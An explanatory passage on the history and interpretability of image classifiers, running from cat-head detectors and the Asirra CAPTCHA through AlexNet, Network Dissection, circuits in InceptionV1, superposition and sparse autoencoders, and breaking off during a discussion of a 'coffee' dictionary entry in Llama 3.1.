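Face detectors work best when the program can first turn and resize every training picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth line up. In *Stationary Features and Cat Detection*, Fleuret and Geman (2008) asked, "How does one 'normalize' the pose of a cat?" A cat may be stretched out, or curled up with its belly behind its head. Training a separate classifier for every posture would leave each with too few pictures.

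Even the head is hard to detect. In 2008, Zhang, Sun and Tang averaged thousands of pictures of cat heads in *Cat Head Detection*. Lining the pictures up by the ears gave clear ears but a blurred face. Lining them up by the eyes made the markings of the face visible but blurred the outline of the head. A compromise between the two blurred both, because cats differ too much in the proportions of their heads. Their fur also has more complicated patterns than human skin.

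Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one detector for shape, on pictures aligned by the ears, and another for texture, on pictures aligned by the eyes. A third classifier combined the two results. They computed features by applying the rectangle comparisons of Viola and Jones to maps of edge strength in one direction. If a region contains 300 units of horizontal gradient and its neighbour 100, the feature is (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. They also allowed comparisons between two perpendicular directions.

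They collected 10,000 cat pictures, mostly from the photo site Flickr, and marked nine points on each head by hand. They compared the detectors on 3,000 of these pictures, with each detector set to produce 100 false alarms in total. The shape detector, the texture detector and one trained on the compromise alignment each found between 74% and 78% of the heads, while the combination found 92%. Plain brightness rectangles, which had worked well on human faces, did worst of all the features they tried. Most of these cats were facing the camera, which made the task easier than finding a cat in any position.

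Fleuret and Geman wanted to find the body as well. They used 2,330 pictures containing 1,988 cats, many from a website called RateMyKitten, and marked each cat's head with a circle and its belly with a dot. Their program first searches for possible heads. For each candidate, it then tries different belly positions and places its measuring windows relative to both. One feature compares the distribution of grey levels in a window between head and belly with that in a window near the belly, because a cat's coat usually continues from head to body, while the background beside the cat looks different. This works for a stretched cat as well as a curled one, because the windows move with the animal.

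When set to find 90% of the cats, the program gave 5.85 false alarms per picture, compared with 12.84 for separately trained head and body detectors. When set to find 50%, it gave 0.12, compared with 0.33. More than two thirds of the false alarms were on or very near a cat, so the program had often detected the cat but got its position wrong. Fleuret and Geman could give a reason for individual features, but each of the program's two classifiers combined 2,500 thresholded measurements.

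### Telling cats from dogs

A program can find a cat in a living room without being able to tell cats from dogs. Telling them apart became a practical problem in 2007, when Elson, Douceur and colleagues, in *Asirra*, proposed a test to keep automated programs off websites. A visitor sees 12 photographs of cats and dogs and has to pick out the cats. People passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. Elson and colleagues expected computers to pass no more than once in 54,000 attempts unless machine vision made a major advance. A program that guessed at random on each photograph would pass once in 4,096 attempts, so their figure presumably includes other safeguards.

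About a year later, Golle (2008) did much better in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*. Classifiers trained on measurements of colour and texture got 82.7% of the photographs right. A program must get all 12 photographs right to pass, which at that accuracy would happen about 10% of the time (0.827^12). Golle reports 10.3%, whereas Asirra's designers had estimated 0.2% for a machine-vision attack. The features don't include whiskers or pointed ears, so people's usual explanation of how cats differ from dogs would be false for this program.

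*Classification, Detection and Segmentation of Deformable Animals in Images* (2011), a thesis by Omkar Parkhi, again uses the head to detect cats. A cat's head keeps its shape better than its body, and its coat tends to be similar all over. Parkhi and his colleagues therefore find the head with a deformable parts model, sample the fur there, and use the sample's colour and texture to find the rest of the animal. This worked much better than a template for the whole body. According to the thesis, such models raised the chance of passing Asirra by more than 30%. If that means percentage points on top of Golle's result, the chance was above 40%, which requires classifying about 93% of individual photographs correctly.

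The same group's *Cats and dogs*, from 2012, classifies pets into 37 breeds by combining the shape of the face with a description of the fur. The description is a "bag of words", a count of how often each "visual word" occurs in the picture. A visual word is a group of similar small patches of fur, formed during training. A person may be able to call one of these groups "stripes", but the patches in another may be only numerically similar.

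### How much of such a detector people could describe

The engineers had written every formula and could say what each number measured. Training determined which measurements were used and how much each counted.

| Design | What people specified | What training set |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle cascade | The types of rectangle comparison and the arrangement in stages | Which 6,061 comparisons to use, with their thresholds and votes |
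| Oriented gradients | The cells, directions and rescaling | A weight for each tally, 3,780 in a pedestrian window |
| Parts model | The edge tallies and the form of the penalty for moving | What each part looks like, where it belongs and what moving it costs |
| AlexNet | The number, size and type of the layers | About 60 million weights, including those that define the features |

Knowing what a feature measures does not always explain why it helps. An engineer can say that every feature in the cascade subtracts one block of pixels from the block next to it, and can explain why the first few help to recognise a face. But there may be no such explanation for a feature that is wrong 45% of the time and that AdaBoost picked to correct the mistakes of hundreds of others. Reading out all 6,061 comparisons at ten seconds each would take about 17 hours, and the listener would still not know why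 most of them help.

Such a detector therefore differs from a neural network only in degree. A rectangle feature is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights of +1, −1 and 0 in the simplest case, followed by a threshold. A single stage of the cascade amounts to a small network with one layer of these units and a weighted vote on top. Its designers restricted the first-layer weights to rectangles, which anyone can describe. In AlexNet, training sets the first-layer weights without that restriction, and seven more trained layers follow. Rectangle features are much easier to put into words as a result, but neither system comes with an explanation of how thousands of terms add up to an answer.

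Long before neural networks took over, Viola and Jones gave up a short explanation to gain accuracy. They built a first filter from only the two features that are easy to explain, and set its threshold to keep every face in their validation set. It also kept 40% of the windows without a face. A detector with 200 features kept only one such window in 14,084, but missed 5% of the faces.

### The change of 2012

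Neural networks overtook hand-engineered features in the 2012 ImageNet competition, where an answer counted as wrong if the correct class wasn't among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet, a neural network entered by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-engineered features, had 26.2%. AlexNet's result came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional pictures, but five networks without those pictures still reached 16.4%. By 2015 the best entry, also a neural network, had an error rate below 4%.

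In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes this as part of a pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while and satisfies them. Then a general method that can use more computing power does better. Sutton gives chess, Go and speech recognition as other examples. In vision, he says, researchers once searched for edges or used other features they had designed, but modern networks use only convolution (applying the same weights at every position) and some kinds of invariance.

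The 2012 results fit this reading quite well. AlexNet needed fast graphics processors and over a million labelled pictures, and its designers didn't build in anything about ears or fur. But the older detectors also learned a great deal from data, and convolution builds in the human knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture. So the competition compared systems with more and less human design, and doesn't show that design is useless.

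Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. The competition is much weaker evidence for this lesson than for the first. It shows that people failed to write down features as good as the ones AlexNet learned. Nobody could have found out by comparing error rates whether people can describe those features now that a network has learned them.

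### Would someone have found a simple rule by now?

Hinton used the same history to argue against expecting explanations. In the 2018 interview where he called requiring them a disaster, he considered a network that decides whether a picture shows a pedestrian. If there were any simple rules for this, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the remark in a broader case against trying to explain networks through their components.

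Researchers' failure to find rules for recognising objects before 2012 is weak evidence about what they could find by studying a trained network. They had plenty of time, since Seymour Papert at MIT planned a summer project to have students build a large part of a visual system in 1966, more than four decades before AlexNet. But a rule can exist for a long time without anyone finding it. The rule for sexing chicks fits on one sheet of paper, yet Biederman missed it for almost twenty years, until an expert showed him where to look. Researchers before 2012 had no such expert for pictures in general, because people can't say how they recognise things and no program did it well. Researchers can now take a trained network apart and experiment on it.

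Boosting provides better evidence for Hinton than the decades of failure do. AdaBoost tested each of 180,000 simple comparisons, and even the best one had an error rate of around 10%, so no single comparison of this kind is a good rule for recognising faces. But the search didn't test rules built from other kinds of features, and how simple a rule is depends on the terms it can use. "A head above shoulders above legs" is a short and fairly good rule for pedestrians, but a program using it still has to find a head. Hinton is probably right about rules that start from pixels, but his argument doesn't apply to rules whose terms are learned features, provided that people can find out what those features mean.

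He also changed the question, from why the network in his example thought there was a pedestrian to what rules would solve the task. A faithful explanation has to cover the network's mistakes too. There was a very simple explanation for the network that steered by roadside grass, although following the grass is a poor rule for driving.

The two questions are more closely related for an excellent network, because a short, complete account of it would also be an excellent short rule. AI Frontiers argues that much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. The face detector is a small example. Its first feature could reject many windows for a reason that anyone can understand, and nearly all of the other 6,060 were there for the windows that this feature alone could not classify.

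## Learned features that do have a readable account

Researchers have worked out what some learned features respond to. The best-known case is a unit that responds to cats' faces, in a network trained without labels.

### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They did not label which frames contained cats. They used the frames to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. The loss penalised poor reconstruction and having many units active at once. The network had nine layers and a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines.

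The researchers needed labels only afterwards, to search for a cat unit. They used 10,000 cat pictures from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had made for their cat head detector, and 18,409 pictures of other things. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds, counting any activation above the threshold as "cat", and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly.

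As a cat detector, the unit would misclassify about one picture in four, which is less impressive than its fame suggests. Always answering "no cat" would be right 64.8% of the time, and the best unit in the same network before training got 66%. Le and colleagues also chose the unit and its threshold on the same pictures they scored it on, which may have slightly inflated its score.

Two further checks suggest that the unit responds to cats in particular. The test pictures that activated it most showed cat faces. The researchers also calculated which input would activate it most, and the result looked like a cat's face. They also showed that a similar unit, which responds to human faces, came from the content of the videos. That unit classified 81.7% of its test pictures correctly, but when they removed the frames with detectable faces and retrained the network, the best unit managed only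 72.5%.

Training can produce a unit that people would call "cat face" without anyone specifying one. The name describes what the unit responds to, but not how the network gets from pixels to that response.

### Matching units to a dictionary

Le and colleagues chose a concept and searched for a unit that responded to it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead looked for the concepts that matched each unit. They combined several collections of pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and so on into a dictionary of 1,197 visual concepts. A single pixel could have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

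They applied the method to convolutional layers, where each unit produces a coarse map of activations across the picture. The program enlarges this map to the size of the picture and marks the places where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then compares the marked area with the area people outlined for a concept. The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

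Suppose a unit marks 5,000 pixels in the whole collection, cats cover 50,000, and 4,000 of the marked pixels are on cats. The union is 51,000 pixels, so the score is 4,000 / 51,000, or 0.078. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if it scores above 0.04, so this one would count. The threshold has to be low because the marked area is so small. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels were on cats, the unit would score only 0.1. But a unit with only 2,200 of its 5,000 marked pixels on cats would also pass, with 0.042, although most of what it marks is something else.

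Bau and colleagues therefore asked people to check the program's labels for units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The table gives the number of units for which raters agreed with a description that a person had written earlier, and how often raters accepted the program's label for those units.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Program's labels accepted |
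|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, people could describe about three quarters of the units, and the program found an acceptable label for about 138 of the 256, or 54%. In the first layer, it found one for only about 21 of 96. The dictionary had few words for the patterns that early layers respond to. Colours and textures dominated the labels in the first two layers, while more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. This fits earlier work on AlexNet by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, which found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones, according to Barez and colleagues.

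A label can score well and still be wrong. The program labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". In another network, InceptionV1, the best-matching label for one unit in an early layer is "cat", but the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of a layer's units. Earlier research had suggested that they are not. In a simple mixture, two units with activations *a* for ears and *b* for wheels become 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and −0.8*a* + 0.6*b*, so each new unit depends on both ears and wheels. The next layer can undo the mixing, because 0.6 times the first minus 0.8 times the second gives back *a*, so the network's answers stay the same. When Bau and colleagues mixed all 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer in this way, the number of distinct concepts with a matching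 unit fell by 80%.

This is good evidence that the names reflect an effect of training, and not just people's talent for finding patterns. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, likewise concludes that units are much more interpretable than expected by chance. But the experiment also shows that a network can be just as accurate without readable units, so another network may not have them. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, significantly reduced the number of readable units.

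### Drawing what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation, which doesn't need a dictionary, extends the calculation that Le and colleagues used to get their cat's face. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises a unit's activation, until the picture activates the unit strongly.

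The picture that most strongly activates a first-layer unit is a copy of the unit's weights. For example, if a unit computes 0.8 times the left pixel minus 0.6 times the right one, and the squares of the two pixel values must add up to 1, the activation is highest when the pixel values are 0.8 and −0.6. A deeper unit's weights don't give the picture directly, so the program has to search for it. Researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, because otherwise the search often produces fine-grained noise.

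A visualisation can help show what in a photograph activates a unit. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one unit in InceptionV1 show clocks, which activate it because of their round edges. The unit's visualisation, which contains only what raised the activation, shows just a curve. From the photographs alone, the unit could be mistaken for a clock detector, because a photograph contains many things that happen to occur together.

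### Reading the weights

Naming units makes it possible to read the weights between them. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) compares a network to a computer program whose variables have lost their meanings. Someone who works out that one variable means "wheel" and another means "window" can start to understand the lines of code that use them.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave readable accounts of parts of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), a network Google researchers introduced in 2014. They call a group of features and the weights between them a circuit. One circuit ends in a unit that responds to cars, which receives activations from window and wheel units in earlier layers. The weights depend on position, so windows at the top and wheels at the bottom increase the car unit's activation.

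Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car unit multiplies a window unit's activation by 1 at the top of the image and by −0.5 at the bottom, and multiplies a wheel unit's activation by −0.5 at the top and by 1 at the bottom. If both activations are 2, an upright car gives 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the car unit turns into zero. These weights can be put in ordinary words as "a car has windows above wheels", as long as the window and wheel units really respond to windows and wheels.

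ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1, which was trained on it, has many units for parts of dogs. Its circuit for dogs' heads runs through four layers. Some units respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and over several layers the two groups have negative weights on each other. A later unit combines them and responds to a head facing either way.

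A simplified example shows what the negative weights do. If the evidence is 3 for a left-facing head and 1 for a right-facing head, subtracting each from the other and replacing negative results with zero gives 2 and 0, which add up to an activation of 2 in the combined unit. If a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts gives 3 for both directions, both results and their sum are zero. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find this, because the network could have ignored the arrangement and just responded to a jumble of dog parts. The weights instead roughly implement the rule "a dog's head faces left or right, but not both". This description is incomplete because other connections go from the parts to the later units without passing through the left and right groups.

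The most closely studied circuit detects curves, which are simpler than animals. Ten units in an early layer, called mixed3b, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own angle. They get much of their input from cruder curve units in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a crude unit to a later one with the same angle. The positive weights in this grid form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. Crude units for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same curve. In words, a long curve is a row of short curves aligned with it, with none bending the other way.

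### Testing the curve units

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether "curve" is the right word for these ten units. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand according to whether they contained a curve at the angle of one of the units. Nearly all the pictures that activated the unit strongly contained such a curve. However, strong activations are rare, and most pictures that activate the unit do so weakly and don't contain an obvious curve.

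To judge how much the weak cases matter, the researchers weighted each picture by the unit's output for it. A unit that outputs 100 for one picture and 1 for each of a hundred others gets half its total output from the first picture. By this measure, 55% of the curve unit's output came from pictures that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Some of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that he had missed, partly because he began to see after-images from looking at so many. So "curve" describes the unit's strong responses very well, but it is less certain that it describes the weak ones.

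The researchers also drew artificial curves and varied them one property at a time. The most effective curves raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness had little effect, while changing the angle activated a different one of the ten units. But a barely visible change in a curve's angle or bend could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody would predict from the description "this unit responds to curves".

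In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group put its account to the strongest test so far. Chris Olah wrote the weights of a curve detector by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. Units for edges feed into units for lines, which feed into units for crude curves and then full ones. At each step, the positive weights follow the shape that the next unit should respond to. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but its description is much shorter because most of its units are rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands the unit for one angle also understands the other nine.

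The activations of the hand-written units were close to those of the trained ones on drawn curves with a range of angles and radii. The hand-written units were less robust to variation in colour and texture. This is impressive evidence for the account, because weights based on an account that was only plausible would be unlikely to work.

But a match on drawn curves doesn't establish a match on photographs, or show how accurate InceptionV1 would be if the hand-written units replaced its own. Olah and colleagues also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained curve units. So people know the main algorithm of these ten units, but not all of its details.

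### Do readable units matter more than the rest?

Some researchers doubt that readable units deserve so much attention. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues deleted units by fixing their activations at a constant value and measured how much accuracy the network lost. They also gave each unit a selectivity score, which is the difference between its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. If a network depended mainly on units like the cat neuron, deleting the most selective units should reduce accuracy the most. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without it, and that units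 that didn't respond mainly to one class were about as important as those that did.

The result is evidence against explaining a classifier by its most readable units alone, but weaker evidence that those units do nothing. In the same year, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but could badly reduce accuracy on particular classes. If deleting a unit cuts the accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 80% to 40%, the overall average falls by only 0.04 percentage points. A network may also have several units that do similar work, so the others make up for the deleted one.

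In a 2021 paper, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how well people understand a unit of InceptionV1 from its visualisations. They showed participants pictures that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time when the pictures were feature visualisations and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The task was fairly easy, because one of the new photographs activated the unit strongly and the other hardly at all.

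Better classifiers do not necessarily have clearer units. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar task to collect more than 120,000 responses about units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and several were harder. Network Dissection had suggested the opposite, since Bau and colleagues found more concepts in ResNet, a deeper network, than in GoogLeNet or AlexNet. But they counted distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer, which has 2,048 units in their ResNet and 256 in AlexNet. A larger layer can match more concepts even if a smaller share of its units is readable.

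Visualisations can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the visualisation of a unit showed a pattern of their choice, while the unit's response to ordinary photographs stayed the same. This is possible because pictures produced by optimisation are so different from photographs that a circuit in the network can respond differently to each. They found that unaltered networks also process visualisations quite differently from photographs.

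That is a serious problem for anyone who names a unit by looking at one visualisation. The case for the curve units is much stronger because photographs, drawings, the weights and the hand-written version all support the same account, and few other units have been tested in so many ways.

### How much of a classifier people have read

*Curve Detectors* reports that studying the curve units took months, not the expected week. Those ten units are about 2% of the 480 in their layer, and the circuit's 50,000 weights are roughly 1% of those in InceptionV1. People can often get a rough idea of what other units do from a few pictures, and after thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues believe that most units, or at least most directions, are understandable. They still wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model". Directions matter because some units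 respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a search for directions instead of units found more curve detectors, at angles the original ones did not cover.

InceptionV1 is now old, and many current systems use vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, applied the search for directions to three such models. They labelled 6,600 features by hand and again found curve detectors, in the second layer, that together cover all angles. Features in later layers included one for the foreheads of various animals. For every layer, sixteen people without expertise in the field rated these features as easier to interpret than single units. Features in the middle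 layers, such as those for the gap between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

Kim and colleagues then looked for small circuits of features that could stand in for the whole network. Suppose the score for "cat" is 10 in the full network, 2 when every feature is set to its typical value, and 9 when only the features in the circuit keep their real values. The circuit then accounts for (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or about 88%, of the score. Across circuits of different sizes, this share averaged 94% for an ordinary vision transformer and 82% for CLIP. Circuits built from single units averaged only 61% and 32% for the same two models.

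These figures are high, but they measure whether the circuit gives the right score, which it could do without showing how one feature leads to the next. When the researchers deleted a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its features in later layers fell by only about 54% on average, so the remaining activation must have come through routes the circuit leaves out. Kim and colleagues also average each feature over all positions in the picture, which keeps the circuits small. An explanation of this kind can list "window" and "wheel", but it will usually omit that one is above the other.

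A class may not have a single circuit. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces the connections that vision transformers use to recognise a class. Repeating the search with different pictures of the same class gives circuits with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as intersection over union. Two circuits of 100 connections each would score 0.67 if they shared 80. The paper suggests that researchers should expect a range of plausible circuits instead of one true circuit. Two people could then give different but reasonably faithful accounts of how the same network recognises a cat.

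The circuits can also be far too large to read. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removes as many of AlexNet's connections as possible for each of its 1,000 classes. Typically, 5% of the connections are enough to keep 85% of the original performance, but AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so that leaves about 3 million for a single class. Newer methods replace the weights with features, but there can still be too many to read. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tries to link each feature in a circuit to a concrete visual concept. It starts from an approximation with 1,024 active features in every layer, most of which must be removed before anyone can read the result.

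A small circuit cut from a network may still recognise cats without being the circuit the full network relies on. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, choosing which parts of a network to keep can give good results on vision tasks even if the network's weights are random. The results then come from the choice of parts rather than from training. Researchers therefore have to check whether the full network uses the small circuit by changing the circuit's features inside the full network.

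## Learned features that do not match one idea each

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something subtle that the three might have in common, but found no sign of it in the feature visualisations, which contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. The dog-head unit that responds to heads facing either left or right isn't polysemantic, since these are two views of the same thing.

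The name "cat face" is wrong for this unit whenever a car activates it. A longer name that lists all three things the unit responds to is accurate, but someone who knows only that the unit is active still can't tell whether there is a cat. Polysemantic units also make the weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the connection between them covers 25 pairs of meanings.

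Such units are not rare. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several groups that reported them in vision models between 2016 and 2020, and cites a study of a small language model whose units responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

One response is to keep the unit and describe its meanings separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. It breaks what activates a unit into small pieces of meaning, groups them, and revises each description by checking it against the unit's activations. The descriptions matched the activations significantly better than ones written in a single pass. For vision models, *PURE* (2024) separates a unit's meanings by finding the different circuits behind them. Neither method explains why a network would combine cats and cars in one unit.

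### Why a network would mix cats with cars

In InceptionV1's car circuit, one unit detects windows above wheels and responds only to cars. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs. The network therefore mixes cars with dogs after it has already separated them. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. They think it leaves units free for other tasks.

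Suppose a toy layer has two units, which can output negative numbers, but has to store three features: "cat face", "car front" and "teapot". Each feature gets a direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees from the other two. The vectors of length 1 in these directions are (1, 0) for the cat face, (−0.5, 0.87) for the car front and (−0.5, −0.87) for the teapot.

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching coordinate of the feature and adds the results. If only a car front is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The "car front" reading is then 1, as it should be, and the "cat face" reading is −0.5. The usual rule that turns negative totals into zero removes this false reading. If a cat face and a car front are both present, their directions add to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1.

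| Present in the picture | "Cat face" | "Car front" | "Teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car front | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat face and car front | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all three present, the directions cancel out and the layer registers nothing.

How well a network can store three features in two units depends on how often the features occur together. If each feature appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 3 pictures out of 10,000, so the network can store the third feature with almost no loss of accuracy. If each appeared in half of all pictures, two or more would appear together half of the time, and the readings would often be wrong.

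Larger layers can store many more features. A layer can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has units, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Two random directions in a layer of 400 units typically cause a false reading of about 0.05 rather than 0.5. But these errors add up, and 100 other features present at full strength would typically cause a total error of about 0.5. So the layer can store a great many features only if few of them are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small models can store more features this way than they have dimensions.

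This explanation only partly fits the cat unit. Cats and cars rarely fill the same photograph, but cat faces and cat legs often appear together. Other units may compensate for the ambiguity.

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, as when Bau and colleagues mixed the units of AlexNet by rotating the axes. Rotating the axes back undoes this. In superposition there are more features than axes, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

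### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to undo superposition have to find the directions without knowing how many there are or what they stand for. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the original network's activations.

They begin by running the first network on many inputs and recording the activations of one layer. The autoencoder has a dictionary of entries, often four to eight times as many as the layer has units, and each entry has its own direction. For each recorded vector, the autoencoder calculates how active every entry should be, as a weighted sum of the layer's activations with negative totals turned into zero. It then multiplies each entry's direction by that entry's activation and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original vector. Training adjusts the weights and the directions to reduce this loss:

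loss = (squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the entries' activations)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes as many entries as possible to zero, with a strength λ that researchers choose. Together they favour dictionaries that rebuild each vector from a few entries, which is appropriate if each input contains only a few of the stored features.

In the toy layer, a picture with only a cat face gives the vector (1, 0). Suppose the dictionary has an entry for each of the three directions, and λ is 0.1. With the cat entry at 1 and the others at zero, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.1. Lowering the cat entry to 0.95 adds a squared error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.095, so the loss falls to 0.0975. The penalty makes the autoencoder understate every feature a little. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number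 of the most active entries, commonly between 32 and 150, and setting the rest to zero.

After training, people or language models name the entries by looking at what activates them. Sparse autoencoders produced both the additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the vision transformer features that volunteers found easier to interpret than single units, so the method does at least some of what its inventors hoped.

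But a dictionary of readable entries can miss what makes a network accurate. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. Its accuracy rose from 94% after one pass through the training pictures to 98% after five, which cut its mistakes by two thirds. The researchers extracted concepts from both versions and displayed the pictures that activated each concept most. With one dictionary method, the displays for the two versions looked almost the same, and a sparse autoencoder didn't reveal the difference either.

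The improvement was in small activations, on digits for which the earlier version had lower confidence, and showing only the strongest examples leaves those out. Kondapaneni and colleagues propose comparing the two networks directly, by looking for groups of pictures that one represents as similar and the other doesn't. That works for finding differences, but it doesn't describe either network by itself.

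### No single list of entries

Dictionaries for the same layer have different entries depending on their size, so it is hard to treat any one of them as a list of the network's ideas. Anthropic's researchers trained dictionaries of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The smallest, with a million entries, had one for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest, with 34 million, had eleven, as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. The researchers believed that even the largest was orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

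An entry for cats could split in the same way, into breeds, postures or combinations of the two. None of these lists would be wrong, so the number of ideas about cats we count in the network would depend on the size of the dictionary. At the extreme, a dictionary with one entry per training picture could reconstruct every picture's activations from a single entry without explaining anything.

An entry can also be inactive when it should be active. Suppose a network stores "cat" and "Siamese" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and a picture of a Siamese cat activates both. If the dictionary has a separate entry for each, both entries have an activation of 1, and the penalty applies to a total of 2. A single entry that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of only 1.41. Training may therefore produce an entry for Siamese cats that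 includes the "cat" direction, and leave the general "cat" entry at zero for pictures of them. Someone who took the general entry for the network's idea of a cat would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent a Siamese as a cat.

Researchers call this absorption and have found it in language models. Barez and colleagues give the example of an entry for words that start with S, which may stay inactive on "short" because "short" has its own entry. A simpler method often works better if the only question is whether a layer represents cats. A researcher can train a linear classifier on the layer's activations, using pictures labelled "cat" and "not cat", but must know in advance which idea to look for.

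Some dictionary entries duplicate one another, and in a poorly tuned dictionary between 10% and 50% may hardly ever be active. Better tuning reduces this waste. Differences between training runs are more worrying. Barez and colleagues, citing Paulo and Belrose, report that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half of their entries. Frequent entries with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. In an image classifier, an entry for cats could well be stable, but the less common features that decide how it labels difficult pictures would be more likely to differ.

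Every dictionary also leaves part of the activations unexplained, because the reconstruction is never exact. Researchers tested a related kind of dictionary, one that spans several layers, on an 18-layer language model. When they replaced the parts of the model that the dictionary covers with its reconstructions, the model's most likely next word stayed the same for only about half of the texts. They can make the match exact for a particular text by adding the missing part back as a correction, but the correction has no entries to name, so an explanation made only of named entries leaves it out.

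### The coffee entry and the coffin

Ronge and colleagues tested how far the descriptions of dictionary entries can be trusted. They used Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, and published dictionaries with about 32,000 entries for each of its 32 layers. Another language model had written the descriptions. The researchers accepted a description only if the entry was active when the described concept appeared in the text, and if strengthening or weakening the entry changed the model's output accordingly.

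An entry in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" matched its description well. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. The model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unaltered, and with coffee when the researchers strengthened the entry.

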